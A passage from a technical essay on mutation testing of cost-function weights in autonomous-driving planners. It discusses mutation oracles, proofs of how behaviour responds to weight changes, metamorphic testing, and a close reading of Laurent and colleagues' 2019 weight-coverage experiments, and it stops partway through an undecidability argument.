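Software testers call a mutant with several changes a higher-order mutant, and *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes that the number of possible mutants grows combinatorially with the number of changes. Six weights form 15 pairs, and trying seven multipliers for each weight in a pair gives 735 mutants. Deleting both terms in each pair gives only 15, which is enough to expose an overlap like the one above. For larger groups, Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and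 Beyond*, says that calculating responsibility in full is intractable except in very small systems, but manageable if the search covers only components above a minimum score. A minimum of 1/2 would limit the search to single terms and pairs.

Changes can also cancel each other. Wong, Meinicke and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants*, searched programs for combinations of changes that are harder to detect than the individual changes. Most of those they found had fewer than four changes, usually within the same method or class. In an objective with only two terms, doubling either weight may change the agent's choice, but doubling both never does, because their ratio stays the same. Testing pairs can therefore supplement testing single changes but not replace it. A tester who can't test every pair could start with pairs of terms that penalise the same candidates.

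### When a term matters only at ten times its weight

Suppose a term for tyre wear favours a rival path by 0.2, but the rival is 1.5 behind overall. The decision flips when the weight is 8.5 times as large, so a mutant that doubles the weight survives, while one that multiplies it by ten is killed. This scenario covers the tyre-wear weight by the 2019 definition, even though the term had no effect on the choice at its real weight. Deleting the term would only have increased the chosen path's lead.

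Laurent and colleagues raised this doubt about weights even more extreme than those in their mutants, but it also applies to a tenfold change. One answer is to consider only weights that a designer might plausibly use. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2018) studies the stability of weighted rankings within such an "acceptable" range. The range may be narrow. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model tunes a car's cost function using whole-number weights from 0 to 10, so a weight of 1 could rise tenfold but a weight of 5 could only double.

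Designers can also be wrong by far more than a factor of ten, especially about safety. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined nine published reward functions for training self-driving cars and calculated the crash rate above which each would score driving below staying parked. Even the lowest of these rates was 2,000 times the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The rate falls roughly in proportion as the collision penalty rises, so even that function's penalty would have to be about 2,000 times as large to match the drunk teenagers' rate. These functions come from research papers, and a commercial planner's weights may be much better calibrated, but they are a reason not to dismiss a tenfold increase in a safety weight as unrealistic.

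Instead of choosing one cutoff, a tester can report the mildest increase and the mildest decrease in the weight that killed a mutant. If deleting the tyre-wear term changes a path, the term affected the choice of path at its real weight. If only the tenfold increase changes a path, the suite contains a decision in which tyre wear counted against the chosen path but other terms easily outweighed it.

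## How different must the behaviour be before a weight counts as covered?

The *mutation oracle* is the rule for deciding whether a mutant's behaviour differs enough from the original's. The same mutant in the same scenario can survive under one oracle and not under another, so a tester who reports that a suite covers a weight should also report the oracle.

### From a candidate's cost to a near miss

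A new weight can make a difference at five levels. It can change the cost of a candidate, the ranking of the candidates, the candidate the agent chooses, the path the car drives over the whole scenario, or an outcome, such as whether the car comes within a metre of a cyclist.

The lorry example separates the first three. The car could stay behind the lorry (A), squeeze past it (B) or accelerate hard and pass with plenty of room (C). Here is what happens as the safety weight falls from its original value of 10:

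| Safety weight | Costs of A, B and C | Ranking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, 8.2, 7.5 | A, C, B | A |
| 9 | 6.9, 7.7, 7.4 | A, C, B | A |
| 8 | 6.8, 7.2, 7.3 | A, B, C | A |
| 6 | 6.6, 6.2, 7.1 | B, A, C | B |

A weight of 9 changes only the costs, a weight of 8 also changes the ranking, and a weight of 6 changes the choice.

Even if a changed weight makes the planner choose a different plan, the car may follow the same path. Many planners look several seconds ahead, follow the chosen plan for a fraction of a second and then plan again, so two plans that differ only in their last two seconds may move the car in the same way. Even if the path changes, the outcome may stay the same if the car still passes the cyclist at a safe distance.

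If the simulator is deterministic, a difference at one level implies a difference at every earlier level, so a tester who compares outcomes will find fewer covered weights than one who compares costs.

Weak mutation looks for a change in internal state, so it corresponds to comparing costs. Comparing rankings is closer to firm mutation, an intermediate standard. *Weak, Firm, and Strong Mutation* (2015) explains that firm mutation requires the change to spread some distance from where it began, but doesn't require a test to detect it. Strong mutation compares outputs, which depend on what the tester treats as the program. The output is the chosen candidate if the program is a single planning step, or the path if it is a whole simulation.

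Checks at the early levels take little computation. *Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants and Speed up Mutation Analysis* (2013) points out that a tester can find weak kills by running only the original program. The tester can then skip any mutant that doesn't change the internal state, which reduced the number of mutants to analyse by 12% and the total running time by 26% on average. For a memoryless planner that logs every candidate's terms, the tester can recompute the costs under a new weight and skip the simulation if no choice would change.

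Laurent and colleagues used three oracles in 2019 that all compare finished paths but differ in which part of the path they examine. They loosely compared these oracles to weak and strong mutation because some are harder to satisfy than others, but none is weak mutation in the original sense, because a finished path is an output. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) lists a separate condition, revealability, which requires the tester to observe part of the incorrect output.

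The distinction helps the tester decide what to do about mutants that survive. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes a tool that sorts undetected changes into "no-propagation" cases, where the change never reaches the test code, and "weak-oracle" cases, where it does but no check catches it. If a weight's mutants never change the path, the tester needs another scenario or a more extreme multiplier. If they change the path but the oracle doesn't detect the change, a different oracle may be enough.

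### Three ways to compare two paths

Let p(t) be the position of the original car at time t, q(t) the position of the mutant, and o_j(t) the position of another object j. The three oracles of Laurent and colleagues report a kill under these conditions:

```
Path:     max over t of |p(t) - q(t)|  >  θ_P

Safety:   |minDis(p) - minDis(q)|  >  θ_S
          where minDis(p) = min over t and j of |p(t) - o_j(t)|

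Comfort:  |comf(p) - comf(q)|  >  θ_C
          where comf(p) = max over t of |acceleration of p at t|
```

The path oracle measures the largest displacement between the two cars at any timestep. The safety oracle compares how close each car came to any other object, and the comfort oracle compares the cars' highest accelerations. An expert must choose the thresholds θ_P, θ_S and θ_C. Laurent and colleagues set all three to zero in their experiments, which made the oracles easier to compare.

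Suppose the original car passes a parked van at a distance of 3 metres, then speeds up at 2 m/s² for three seconds until the scenario ends. One mutant passes half a metre closer and otherwise drives the same way. Another passes the van as the original does, but then speeds up at 3 m/s².

| Car | Largest displacement | Smallest distance | Highest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3 m | 2 m/s² |
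| Closer pass | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| Faster exit | 4.5 m | 3 m | 3 m/s² |

With every threshold at 0.4, the path oracle kills both mutants, the safety oracle kills only the mutant that passes closer, and the comfort oracle kills only the one that exits faster.

With a threshold of zero, the path oracle counts a displacement of one millimetre as a difference in behaviour. Setting a higher threshold requires deciding how much displacement matters. The oracle compares positions at the same moment, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second that follows the same line half a second late is displaced by 7.5 metres.

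Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Decision Optimality of Autonomous Driving via Metamorphic Testing*, faced a similar problem in deciding whether a car had abandoned its best path. They compared paths on a grid of the lanes rather than requiring an exact match, because two slightly different paths can both be optimal. If the unchanged agent also varies from run to run, a fixed threshold is not enough and the tester needs a statistical comparison.

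### Why every safety kill is also a path kill

The smallest distance to other objects can't change by more than the largest displacement. To see why, call the largest displacement d, and suppose the original car comes closest to any object at time t, when it is m metres from a van. At that moment, the mutant is at most d metres from where the original car was. By the triangle inequality, the mutant is then at most m + d metres from the van:

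```
|q(t) - o(t)|  ≤  |q(t) - p(t)| + |p(t) - o(t)|  ≤  d + m
```

The mutant's smallest distance over the whole scenario, m′, is therefore at most m + d. Swapping the two cars in the argument shows that m is at most m′ + d, so |m − m′| ≤ d. If the safety oracle reports a change greater than some threshold, the largest displacement, d, must also exceed that threshold, so the path oracle reports a kill too.

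The proof only works if the van is in the same place in both runs. This holds in the 2019 simulator, but it can fail when other road users react to the car. If the mutant drifts 0.2 metres towards the centre line and an oncoming driver swerves a metre away, the smallest distance may grow by much more than 0.2 metres.

The same inference holds for the comfort oracle only when both thresholds are zero. Two cars that are in the same place at every moment have the same accelerations, so a difference in acceleration implies some difference in position. Laurent and colleagues used this to check their code, requiring the other two oracles to measure no difference whenever the path oracle measured none.

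Above zero, the path and comfort thresholds can't be set to the same value, because the first is in metres and the second is in metres per second squared. A large change in acceleration can also produce a tiny displacement. A mutant that brakes at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second, then accelerates at 4 m/s² for another tenth to recover its speed, ends up only 4 centimetres behind a car that drove steadily. A comfort threshold of 3 m/s² would detect this change, but a path threshold of 5 centimetres would not.

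### An oracle has to measure what its term is for

In the 2019 experiments, removing the speed-limit penalty changed the car's path but neither its smallest distance to other objects nor its highest acceleration. None of the three oracles measures speed. In the one scenario that covered the penalty, two objects cross closely in front of the car. Without the penalty, the car gets out of danger faster but comes just as close to the objects. A tester who used only the safety oracle might therefore conclude that the penalty had no effect, even though removing it changed the car's speed.

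A better oracle for a speeding penalty would compare top speeds, or the time each car spends above the limit. For a penalty on sideways acceleration, the tester could compare the highest sideways acceleration instead of the highest overall acceleration, an alternative that Laurent and colleagues mention.

Oracles that record only an extreme value can also miss changes elsewhere in a run. If the car brakes hard for a pedestrian in the first five seconds, a mutant could drive much more smoothly for the next minute without changing its highest acceleration. An average or a count of harsh movements would show the difference.

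Another option is to count only changes in behaviour that break a stated requirement. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) warns that an oracle misses a failure if it doesn't check the part of the output that contains the wrong value, and it develops a form of mutation testing that measures a suite against a stated requirement. For the speeding penalty, the requirement might be that the car never exceeds the limit by more than 5 km/h. A mutant would count as killed if it broke the requirement in a scenario where the original met it. This is stricter than looking for any change in speed, but it misses a weight that only affects how far below the limit the car drives.

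An especially demanding requirement is that the change in behaviour must prevent a collision. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) define a collision as avoidable if some other configuration of the planner would have prevented it. They compared two ways to find such collisions. One searches for a collision first and then for a configuration that avoids it, and the other searches for both together. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, because the first method sometimes selected collisions so severe that no configuration could prevent them.

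In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) use a new set of weights as the altered configuration. Their search tries to make the difference in danger as large as possible and the change in the weights as small as possible. They warn that weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others. Their oracle can therefore show that the planner could have avoided a particular crash, but not that the new weights are better.

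### Which way should the behaviour move?

Calò and colleagues look for an improvement, but under the three oracles of 2019 a change in either direction counts, so a mutant that passes a van a metre closer and one that passes a metre further away are both killed. For a single decision, though, the tester knows in advance that raising a term's weight can't make the agent choose an option that does worse on that term, provided the agent always picks the candidate with the lowest weighted total.

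The proof takes two inequalities. Let T(x) be an option's value on the term before weighting, and let R(x) be the total of its other weighted terms. Suppose the agent picks option x when the weight is w, and option y when the weight has a larger value, v. Each option was at least as cheap as the other at the weight that selected it:

```
R(x) + w*T(x)  ≤  R(y) + w*T(y)
R(y) + v*T(y)  ≤  R(x) + v*T(x)
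```

Adding the two lines cancels R(x) and R(y), and rearranging what remains gives:

```
(v - w) * (T(y) - T(x))  ≤  0
```

Since v is larger than w, T(y) can't be larger than T(x). *Penalty Methods* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013) uses this argument for a technique that replaces a constraint with a penalty and raises the penalty in steps. It also proves that the rest of the cost, R, can't fall as the penalty's weight rises. Neither proof requires the terms to be smooth, so both apply to flat penalties. For example, raising a speeding penalty can't make the planner switch from a candidate within the limit to one above it.

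In the lorry example, changing the comfort weight from its original value of 2 gives:

| Comfort weight | Choice | Acceleration | Risk | Delay | Other weighted terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 6 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5 + 2.2 = 7.2 |

Each time the comfort weight rises, acceleration falls and the weighted total of the other terms rises. Delay, one of those terms, rises and then falls. With only two objectives, improving one can never improve the other, as *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves for weights that add up to one. With three or more, the result determines only which way the term whose weight changed and the weighted total of the others move.

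### Finding a bug without knowing the right path

The direction result lets the tester use a weight mutant to test the planner as well as the suite. Suppose a programmer swaps two variables, so the comfort weight of 2 multiplies delay and the delay weight of 1 multiplies acceleration. The costs of A, B and C are now 10, 9.9 and 5, and the car takes C. When the tester sets the comfort weight to 0, the costs become 2, 5.5 and 4, and the car takes A.

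Lowering the comfort weight reduced the acceleration from 3 to 1, which can't happen if the weight is attached to the right term and the planner picks the candidate that minimises the objective. The tester has therefore found a bug without knowing which path the car should have taken. An oracle that checks only for a difference would miss the bug and count the comfort weight as covered.

Showing that a changed weight never moves the choice in the wrong direction is weaker evidence than showing that it changes the choice in some scenario, because a planner that ignored all its weights would pass the first test. The tester should therefore check both.

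Many planners don't find the exact minimum, because they examine a random sample of candidates or stop searching early. If the planner always gets within e of the lowest cost, each of the two inequalities gains an allowance of e, and the same addition gives:

```
T(y) - T(x)  ≤  2e / (v - w)
```

The behaviour can then move slightly in the wrong direction without a bug, but the larger the change to the weight, the less it can move that way. If e is 0.9, raising the comfort weight from 2 to 3 could increase the acceleration by up to 1.8, while raising the weight from 2 to 20 could increase it by at most 0.1.

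The result can fail over a sequence of decisions, even if the planner minimises its cost exactly at each one. Suppose a car approaching a queue of traffic can either brake gently, with an acceleration of 1 m/s² and no other costs, or keep its speed, with no acceleration and a closeness cost of 3. With a comfort weight of 2, braking costs 2, so the car brakes. With a weight of 4, braking costs 4, so the car keeps its speed. A few seconds later it has to brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a crash, so doubling the comfort weight has made the ride less comfortable.

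The proof assumes that both cars choose from the same set of candidates, which may no longer be true after their first different decision. A tester can still apply the check at that first decision. The result also holds for a whole run if the agent picks the complete course of action that minimises the objective, and the oracle measures the same total that appears in the objective. For example, if the objective adds up acceleration at every timestep, the oracle must measure that sum, not the highest acceleration.

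### Metamorphic testing of planners

Checking direction is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes an input and checks a known relation between the old and new outputs. This helps when nobody knows what the correct output is. Most metamorphic tests of planners change the scenario, but a weight mutant changes the agent's objective instead.

Cheng and colleagues start with a scenario in which a person has confirmed that the car takes the best path. They then add other vehicles or obstacles that leave this path open, so if the car takes a substantially different path, it has probably made a poor decision. From four starting points on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, their method found an average of 46.0 scenarios with such decisions, against 19.7 for the best alternative. The alternatives were random generation and tools designed to find safety failures, so the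 comparison is stronger evidence that poor but safe decisions need their own tests than that this search is the best possible.

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) compares the costs of complete plans, which avoids the difficulty with sequences. It tests trained policies on pairs of starting states. If a policy does worse from the easier state, it has made a mistake there. The method can also use an estimate of how much easier a state is. Suppose a policy reaches the goal from one state at a cost of 10, and a second state is easier by at least 3. The best plan from the second state then costs at most 7, so if the policy's plan from there costs 8, it has made a mistake, even though it did better than from the first state.

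Mutation testing can also help choose metamorphic tests. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) uses mutants to select the states from which a follow-up test is most likely to reveal a suboptimal plan.

Testing with a single metamorphic relation rarely finds every problem. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues, 2024) presents 19 relations for a Panasonic system that assigns robots to orders in a Japanese town. Over more than 900,000 test cases, the relations differed in how well they exposed poor schedules, and most of them did not make any other relation redundant.

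Doubling every weight should leave the car's behaviour exactly the same, because only the ratios between weights matter. This makes doubling another good metamorphic test, although it reveals nothing about coverage. If the car does behave differently, rounding is unlikely to be the reason, because doubling is normally exact in binary arithmetic. Some part of the program is probably comparing the objective's value with a fixed number, as in the earlier emergency-stop example.

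## What have experiments on driving planners found?

Before the 2019 study began, the industrial partner had calibrated its planner and was satisfied with the weights. Laurent and colleagues ran that planner and its 42 mutants through ten scenarios, with the thresholds of all three oracles set to zero. The scenarios covered all six weights under the path oracle, which compares the car's position at every moment. They covered four under the safety oracle, which compares the smallest distances to other objects, and the same four under the comfort oracle, which compares the highest accelerations.

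The table shows how many of the ten scenarios covered each weight under each oracle. The last column lists the multipliers that changed the car's path in at least one scenario.

| Weight | What it does | Path | Safety | Comfort | Multipliers that changed the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Multiplies the largest sideways acceleration | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 10 |
| w2 | Flat penalty for sideways acceleration above a threshold | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0, 1.5, 2, 10 |
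| w3 | Flat penalty for exceeding the speed limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w4 | Flat penalty for acceleration above a threshold | 8 | 3 | 1 | all except 1.1 |
| w5 | Flat penalty for deceleration above a threshold | 6 | 5 | 1 | all except 0.9 |
| w6 | Flat penalty for curvature above a threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The suite covered every weight but killed only 21 of the 42 mutants under the path oracle, 16 under the safety oracle and 7 under the comfort oracle.

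The weights on the acceleration and deceleration penalties, w4 and w5, were the most sensitive. The kill of w4 at 0.9 means, by the flip condition, that in some decision a path that incurred the acceleration penalty lost by less than a tenth of that penalty. The kill of w5 at 1.1 means that the car once chose a path with hard braking over a gentler one that scored worse by less than a tenth of the deceleration penalty.

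The last column also agrees with the earlier argument about extreme multipliers. Wherever a mild change to a weight altered the path, every larger change in the same direction did too. Although w1 and w2 both respond to sideways acceleration, deleting either one alone changed the path in some scenario, so neither completely masked the other.

None of the six weights applies to the distance between the car and other objects. Laurent and colleagues class five of them as related to safety, but those five limit only speed and acceleration. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about a weight on distance, which most people would probably expect a planner's safety weight to apply to.

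### What the ten scenarios covered

Laurent and colleagues designed nine of the scenarios by hand and tried to include different manoeuvres. A search algorithm designed to find dangerous situations produced the tenth, in which two objects cross closely in front of the car. The planner is built for countries that drive on the left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane.

| Scenario | Weights covered: path | Safety | Comfort |
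|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects cross closely in front | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowing car ahead, faster car behind | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight road, another car going the opposite way in its own lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overtaking a parked car before an oncoming car arrives | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Waiting for an oncoming car, then overtaking a parked car | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Right turn, giving way to an oncoming car | 4 | 4 | 3 |
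| Right turn, giving way to a car from the right | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Right turn into a lane with a car coming the wrong way | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Slowing car ahead | 3 | 3 | 1 |

On the straight road, all 42 mutants drove exactly the same path as the original. This would be expected if driving straight incurs no penalties and involves little acceleration, because no other path would then do enough better on any term to be chosen. Laurent and colleagues say that such a scenario doesn't challenge the planner and that testers should remove it from the suite. That seems too strong if the suite has other purposes. A straight road is a good way to catch a planner that swerves for no reason, even though it doesn't test the weights.

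Laurent and colleagues also conclude that more complicated scenarios cover more weights, but their results support this only loosely. Adding an oncoming car to the parked-car scenario raises the count from two to four, but making the planner's car wait for the oncoming one lowers it to three. The scenario with a slowing car ahead covers three weights whether or not a faster car is approaching from behind, though not the same three. The researchers judged complexity from the scenario descriptions and had no separate measure of it.

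In the right turn across an oncoming car's path, some mutants accelerated harder to cross first, while others waited and accelerated less. As a result, this scenario covered three weights under the comfort oracle, while no other scenario covered more than one. In three scenarios, the safety oracle covered the same weights as the path oracle. Laurent and colleagues explain that the original car already drove close to other objects in those scenarios, so almost any change of path also changed its smallest distance to them.

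Three of the ten scenarios would have been enough to cover all six weights under the path oracle: the one with two objects crossing, the one with a faster car behind, and any one of the six that cover the deceleration penalty. A suite could therefore meet the criterion without including a turn at a junction. But the nine hand-made scenarios together would not have met it, because only the scenario from the search algorithm covered the speed limit.

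### The speed limit and the curvature penalty

Changing the speed-limit weight, w3, affected the car's path in one of 70 simulations, in which the tester deleted the weight and two objects crossed in front of the car. Halving the weight changed nothing, so with the full penalty, the speeding path in that one case must have scored worse than the chosen path by at least half the penalty but less than all of it. If the penalty were 50, as in the invented planner, the gap would have been between 25 and 50. Increasing the weight had no effect in any scenario, as one would expect if the car already kept to the limit whenever it had a reasonable alternative.

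The curvature weight, w6, also affected the path in one simulation out of 70, in which the car ahead was slowing and the car behind was faster. Laurent and colleagues write that relaxing the constraint lets the car escape with a more sudden movement, but their results don't match this explanation. They report a kill only when the weight is ten times as large, which tightens the constraint, and none when the weight is deleted, which relaxes it.

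The results are probably right, but the explanation is probably wrong. Laurent and colleagues also report that deletion and the tenfold increase each covered five weights. If deletion had covered the curvature weight instead of the tenfold increase, those counts would be six and four. A tenfold increase can only push the planner away from a path that incurs the penalty, so the original car must have chosen a path above the curvature threshold. Because doubling the weight wasn't enough to change that choice, the gentler path must have scored worse by at least one but less than nine times the original penalty.

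In the published results, the car made the sharp manoeuvre even with the penalty in place, and the penalty at its real weight had no effect in any of the ten scenarios. This contradicts the published explanation that the penalty was holding the car back from the manoeuvre. A tester who counted a weight as covered only if deleting it changed the path would report that the suite covered five of the six weights.

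Laurent and colleagues describe the altered paths for both weights as safer. Neither path kept the car further from other objects, so "safer" must mean something else, such as getting out of danger sooner.

Of the 140 simulations with mutants of w3 and w6, 138 reproduced the original path exactly. Because the threshold was zero, even slight randomness in the simulator would have produced false kills in many of these runs. The kills in the rest of the experiment are therefore very unlikely to be noise.

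The safety oracle's results also contain an error in the row for halving a weight, which shows two kills, for w4 and w5, but gives the count as 3/6. The counts for each weight add up to 16, which agrees with two kills in that row, whereas the printed row counts add up to 17. Someone may have copied the 3/6 from the path oracle, where halving did kill three mutants. The error doesn't affect which weights the suite covered.

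### Searching for the missing scenarios

Since a search had found the only scenario that covered the speed limit, the same group next searched for coverage directly in *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020). *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes the 2020 paper's two methods. The single-weight method looks for a scenario that covers one chosen weight. The multi-weight method treats the weights as separate goals and looks for scenarios that cover several at once.

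A search of this kind needs a measure of how close each scenario came to killing a mutant, as well as whether the mutant survived. A tester could use the flip condition for this. Suppose the tenfold curvature mutant survives in two scenarios, and the nearest gentler rival is 15 penalties behind in one and 10 in the other. The rival must be less than 9 behind to kill the mutant, so the second scenario is closer, and the search would make small changes to it and try again.

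Searching for scenarios that cover several weights at once could produce a smaller suite, but the weights may require conflicting behavior. For example, a scenario that forces hard braking may leave no room for a sharp turn. Multi-objective searches usually handle such conflicts by keeping a varied set of candidates, each good for a different goal, instead of averaging the goals into one score. In the 2019 experiments, no scenario covered more than four weights under the path oracle.

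*Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) gives avoiding too much curvature as an example of the decisions that the 2020 search tries to cover. It also describes a later search for types of manoeuvre, such as turning and accelerating at the same time, which the National Institute of Informatics announced in *Automated Technique to Discover Automatically Simulation Configurations for Behaviors Hard to Test* (2021). Searching for manoeuvres doesn't require mutants, because the tester can read acceleration and curvature from the path. But it doesn't identify which consideration led to the manoeuvre. For example, a car may accelerate through a turn because it is late or because another car is approaching.

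In the 2019 study, Laurent and colleagues changed one weight at a time and wrote nearly all their scenarios by hand. The survey's claim that the study generated scenarios covering diverse combinations of weights is therefore misleading.

### From coverage to explanation and debugging

In 2021, Laurent and Arcaini compared a criterion based on changing parameters with classic structural coverage on a driving planner, and they report that theirs was effective. Their five-page paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas, so it is better read as a demonstration than as a measurement of how much better the criterion is. They add that the criterion can help explain why the system made a decision during a test. For example, the 2019 speed-limit result shows that the penalty was part of the reason the car didn't get away faster from the two crossing objects. No single weight explains the car's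 path on the straight road.

*Parameter-Based Testing and Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Arcaini, Calò and colleagues, 2021) brought together researchers from the work on weight coverage and from the search for avoidable collisions. In the collision work, Calò and colleagues had also searched for weights that stay close to the original values but reduce the danger in several crash scenarios at once. Other members of the group concluded that no single setting of the weights is best and rebuilt the planner so that it changes its own weights as it drives. Weight coverage would need some adjustment for such a planner. A mutant could multiply whatever value the planner has just selected, but a scenario might then cover the weight at one setting and not at another.

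### Another planner with random weights

Researchers outside the group have studied how a planner's weights affect its driving without using weight coverage. In *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Said, Talj and colleagues ran a planner with 50 random combinations of its five weights. The planner scores paths for smoothness, closeness to the middle of the lane, consistency with the previous plan, and two kinds of safety.

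In two simple scenarios, overtaking two stationary obstacles and overtaking a slow vehicle, the car reached the end with all 50 weight combinations. In a longer scenario with several manoeuvres, it reached the end with 92% of them. An oracle that checked only whether the car finished would therefore have detected no difference in the simple scenarios, even though the driving differed. With the stationary obstacles, some combinations that put more weight on smoothness or consistency produced sideways accelerations above 4 m/s², and the cars' final positions differed by up to about 10 metres.

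As in the 2019 results, the simpler scenarios revealed less about the weights, and an oracle based on outcomes missed differences that were clear in the paths. The comparison is rough because Said and colleagues changed all the weights together. All four failures happened in a narrow gap, with a low weight on sideways safety and a high weight on staying in the middle of the lane, so we can't tell from these runs whether changing only one of those weights would have caused them.

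The planner also rescales each term before weighting it, so that in every decision the best candidate scores 0 on that term and the worst scores 1. If three candidates have smoothness penalties of 0.100, 0.1005 and 0.101, these become 0, 0.5 and 1. A trivial difference then counts as much as a large one. Scenarios would probably cover this planner's weights more easily than those of the 2019 planner, but covering a weight would be weaker evidence that the term had made an important difference.

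### How far the evidence goes

The 2019 study shows that the procedure works on an industrial planner, and that a suite with varied manoeuvres can exercise one weight in eight scenarios and another in only one. Because this is a single example, it doesn't establish how often such differences occur elsewhere, or whether speed and curvature penalties are generally hard to cover. Coverage depends on how the partner calibrated its planner as well as on the scenarios, because the flip condition contains the weight itself. With other settings, the same suite might cover different weights.

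Full coverage in that experiment also depended on two simulations, one with two objects crossing and one with a faster car behind. Removing either one would have left only five of the six weights covered. Laurent and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that the method may be too specific to their partner's planner, although they expect it to work for any program that optimises a weighted function. The important next test was therefore to try other planners, but the group's follow-up searches used the same industrial one. Whether weight coverage and similar measures would generalise was still an open question in the 2022 survey. The group's 2023 work on parameter coverage used a second driving system, Autonomoose, but it was not an independent replication.

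No other group seems to have published an experiment from 2024 to 2026 that applies weight coverage to a driving planner. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists scenario, situation and requirement coverage as criteria for autonomous vehicles, none of which involves the planner's objective. Trinity College Dublin's page *Dr. Thomas Laurent* lists the first author's publications into 2026, and no title after 2023 mentions weight or parameter coverage.

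Recent papers still describe the problem that the criterion addresses. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a criticism that the usual methods of choosing scenario parameters offer no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. *SafePlanner* (2026) says that most earlier work produces many redundant tests because it changes roads and traffic without knowing how the changes affect the planner's internal decisions. *SafePlanner* instead uses a guided search for hazardous behaviour in Baidu Apollo's planner.

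*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing driving systems, which receive frequent updates that may make their behaviour worse. The method searches for test cases that reveal when this has happened. A weight mutant is in effect a very small update, so a tester might be able to use such a tool on the original planner and a mutant to search for a scenario in which they behave differently.

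Even a well-replicated result would apply only to planners whose weights a tester can edit. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) distinguish modular systems, which have a separate module for planning, from end-to-end systems, which are made entirely of machine-learning models. They studied modular systems partly because of their practical relevance in industry, and they describe end-to-end systems as black boxes. An end-to-end system may have no list of weighted terms to change.

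Modular planners could be checked independently with few simulations. Said and colleagues published their planner's cost function and a recommended range for each weight. The 2019 procedure would take 36 simulations per scenario from any one setting within those ranges, or 108 for their three scenarios.

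## What does a covered or uncovered weight tell us?

In the 2019 experiment, the safety oracle left the speed-limit and curvature weights uncovered, but writing more scenarios would have been the wrong response, because that oracle doesn't measure speed or curvature. An uncovered weight has five common explanations, shown here for a speeding penalty:

| Explanation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
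| The suite lacks the right scenario | No scenario gives the car a reason to speed | Add one that does |
| The mutants were too mild | Half the penalty still outweighs the time saved | Try more extreme multipliers, including 0 |
| The oracle measures the wrong thing | The car speeds but passes everything at the same distance | Compare speeds |
| Another term does the same work | A fuel penalty also keeps the car slow | Delete both terms at once |
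| The term can never matter | Another component discards speeding paths before scoring | Tell the designers |

### Telling the explanations apart

The cheapest checks use records that the tester already has, so they should come first:

1. Compare the finished paths of the original and the mutants exactly. If any of them differ, the weight did affect the car, and the oracle either measured the wrong thing or had too high a threshold.
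2. If the paths are identical, look up the term's value for every candidate in the original planner's log. If all the candidates have the same value at every timestep, no multiplier could have changed a decision in these scenarios. Go to step 5.
3. If the values vary, use the flip condition to calculate which multipliers would have changed a decision. If there are any, the mutants were too mild, and the tester has to judge whether such an extreme weight is worth considering.
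4. If no multiplier from zero upwards would have worked, delete the term together with each of the other terms in turn. If deleting a pair changes the path but deleting either term alone does not, the two overlap.
5. Search for a new scenario that kills one of the mutants. If the search finds one, the suite was incomplete.
6. If the search fails, read the code for a reason why the term cannot matter.

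For one uncovered weight out of six, step 4 takes five mutants, or 50 simulations on a suite of ten scenarios. Step 5 may take thousands of simulations, and a failed search is hard to interpret. If a tester draws N scenarios at random and none covers the weight, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/N of the scenarios from that source would cover it. After 3,000 failures, that limit is one in a thousand. But the search could still have missed a situation that covers the weight and arises once in a million drives. The calculation also doesn't apply to a guided search, which doesn't draw its scenarios independently.

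### Why no method can settle every case

Laurent and colleagues note that it is not always possible to determine whether a suitable scenario exists for an uncovered weight. The proof that no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant was about whole programs, but a similar argument applies to a single weight.

Take any computer program P, and build a planner that chooses between going left and going right. Let n be the length of the scenario in timesteps:

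```
term(left)  = 1 if P stops within n steps, otherwise 0
term(right) = 0

cost(left)  = 2 * term(left)
cost(right) = 1
```

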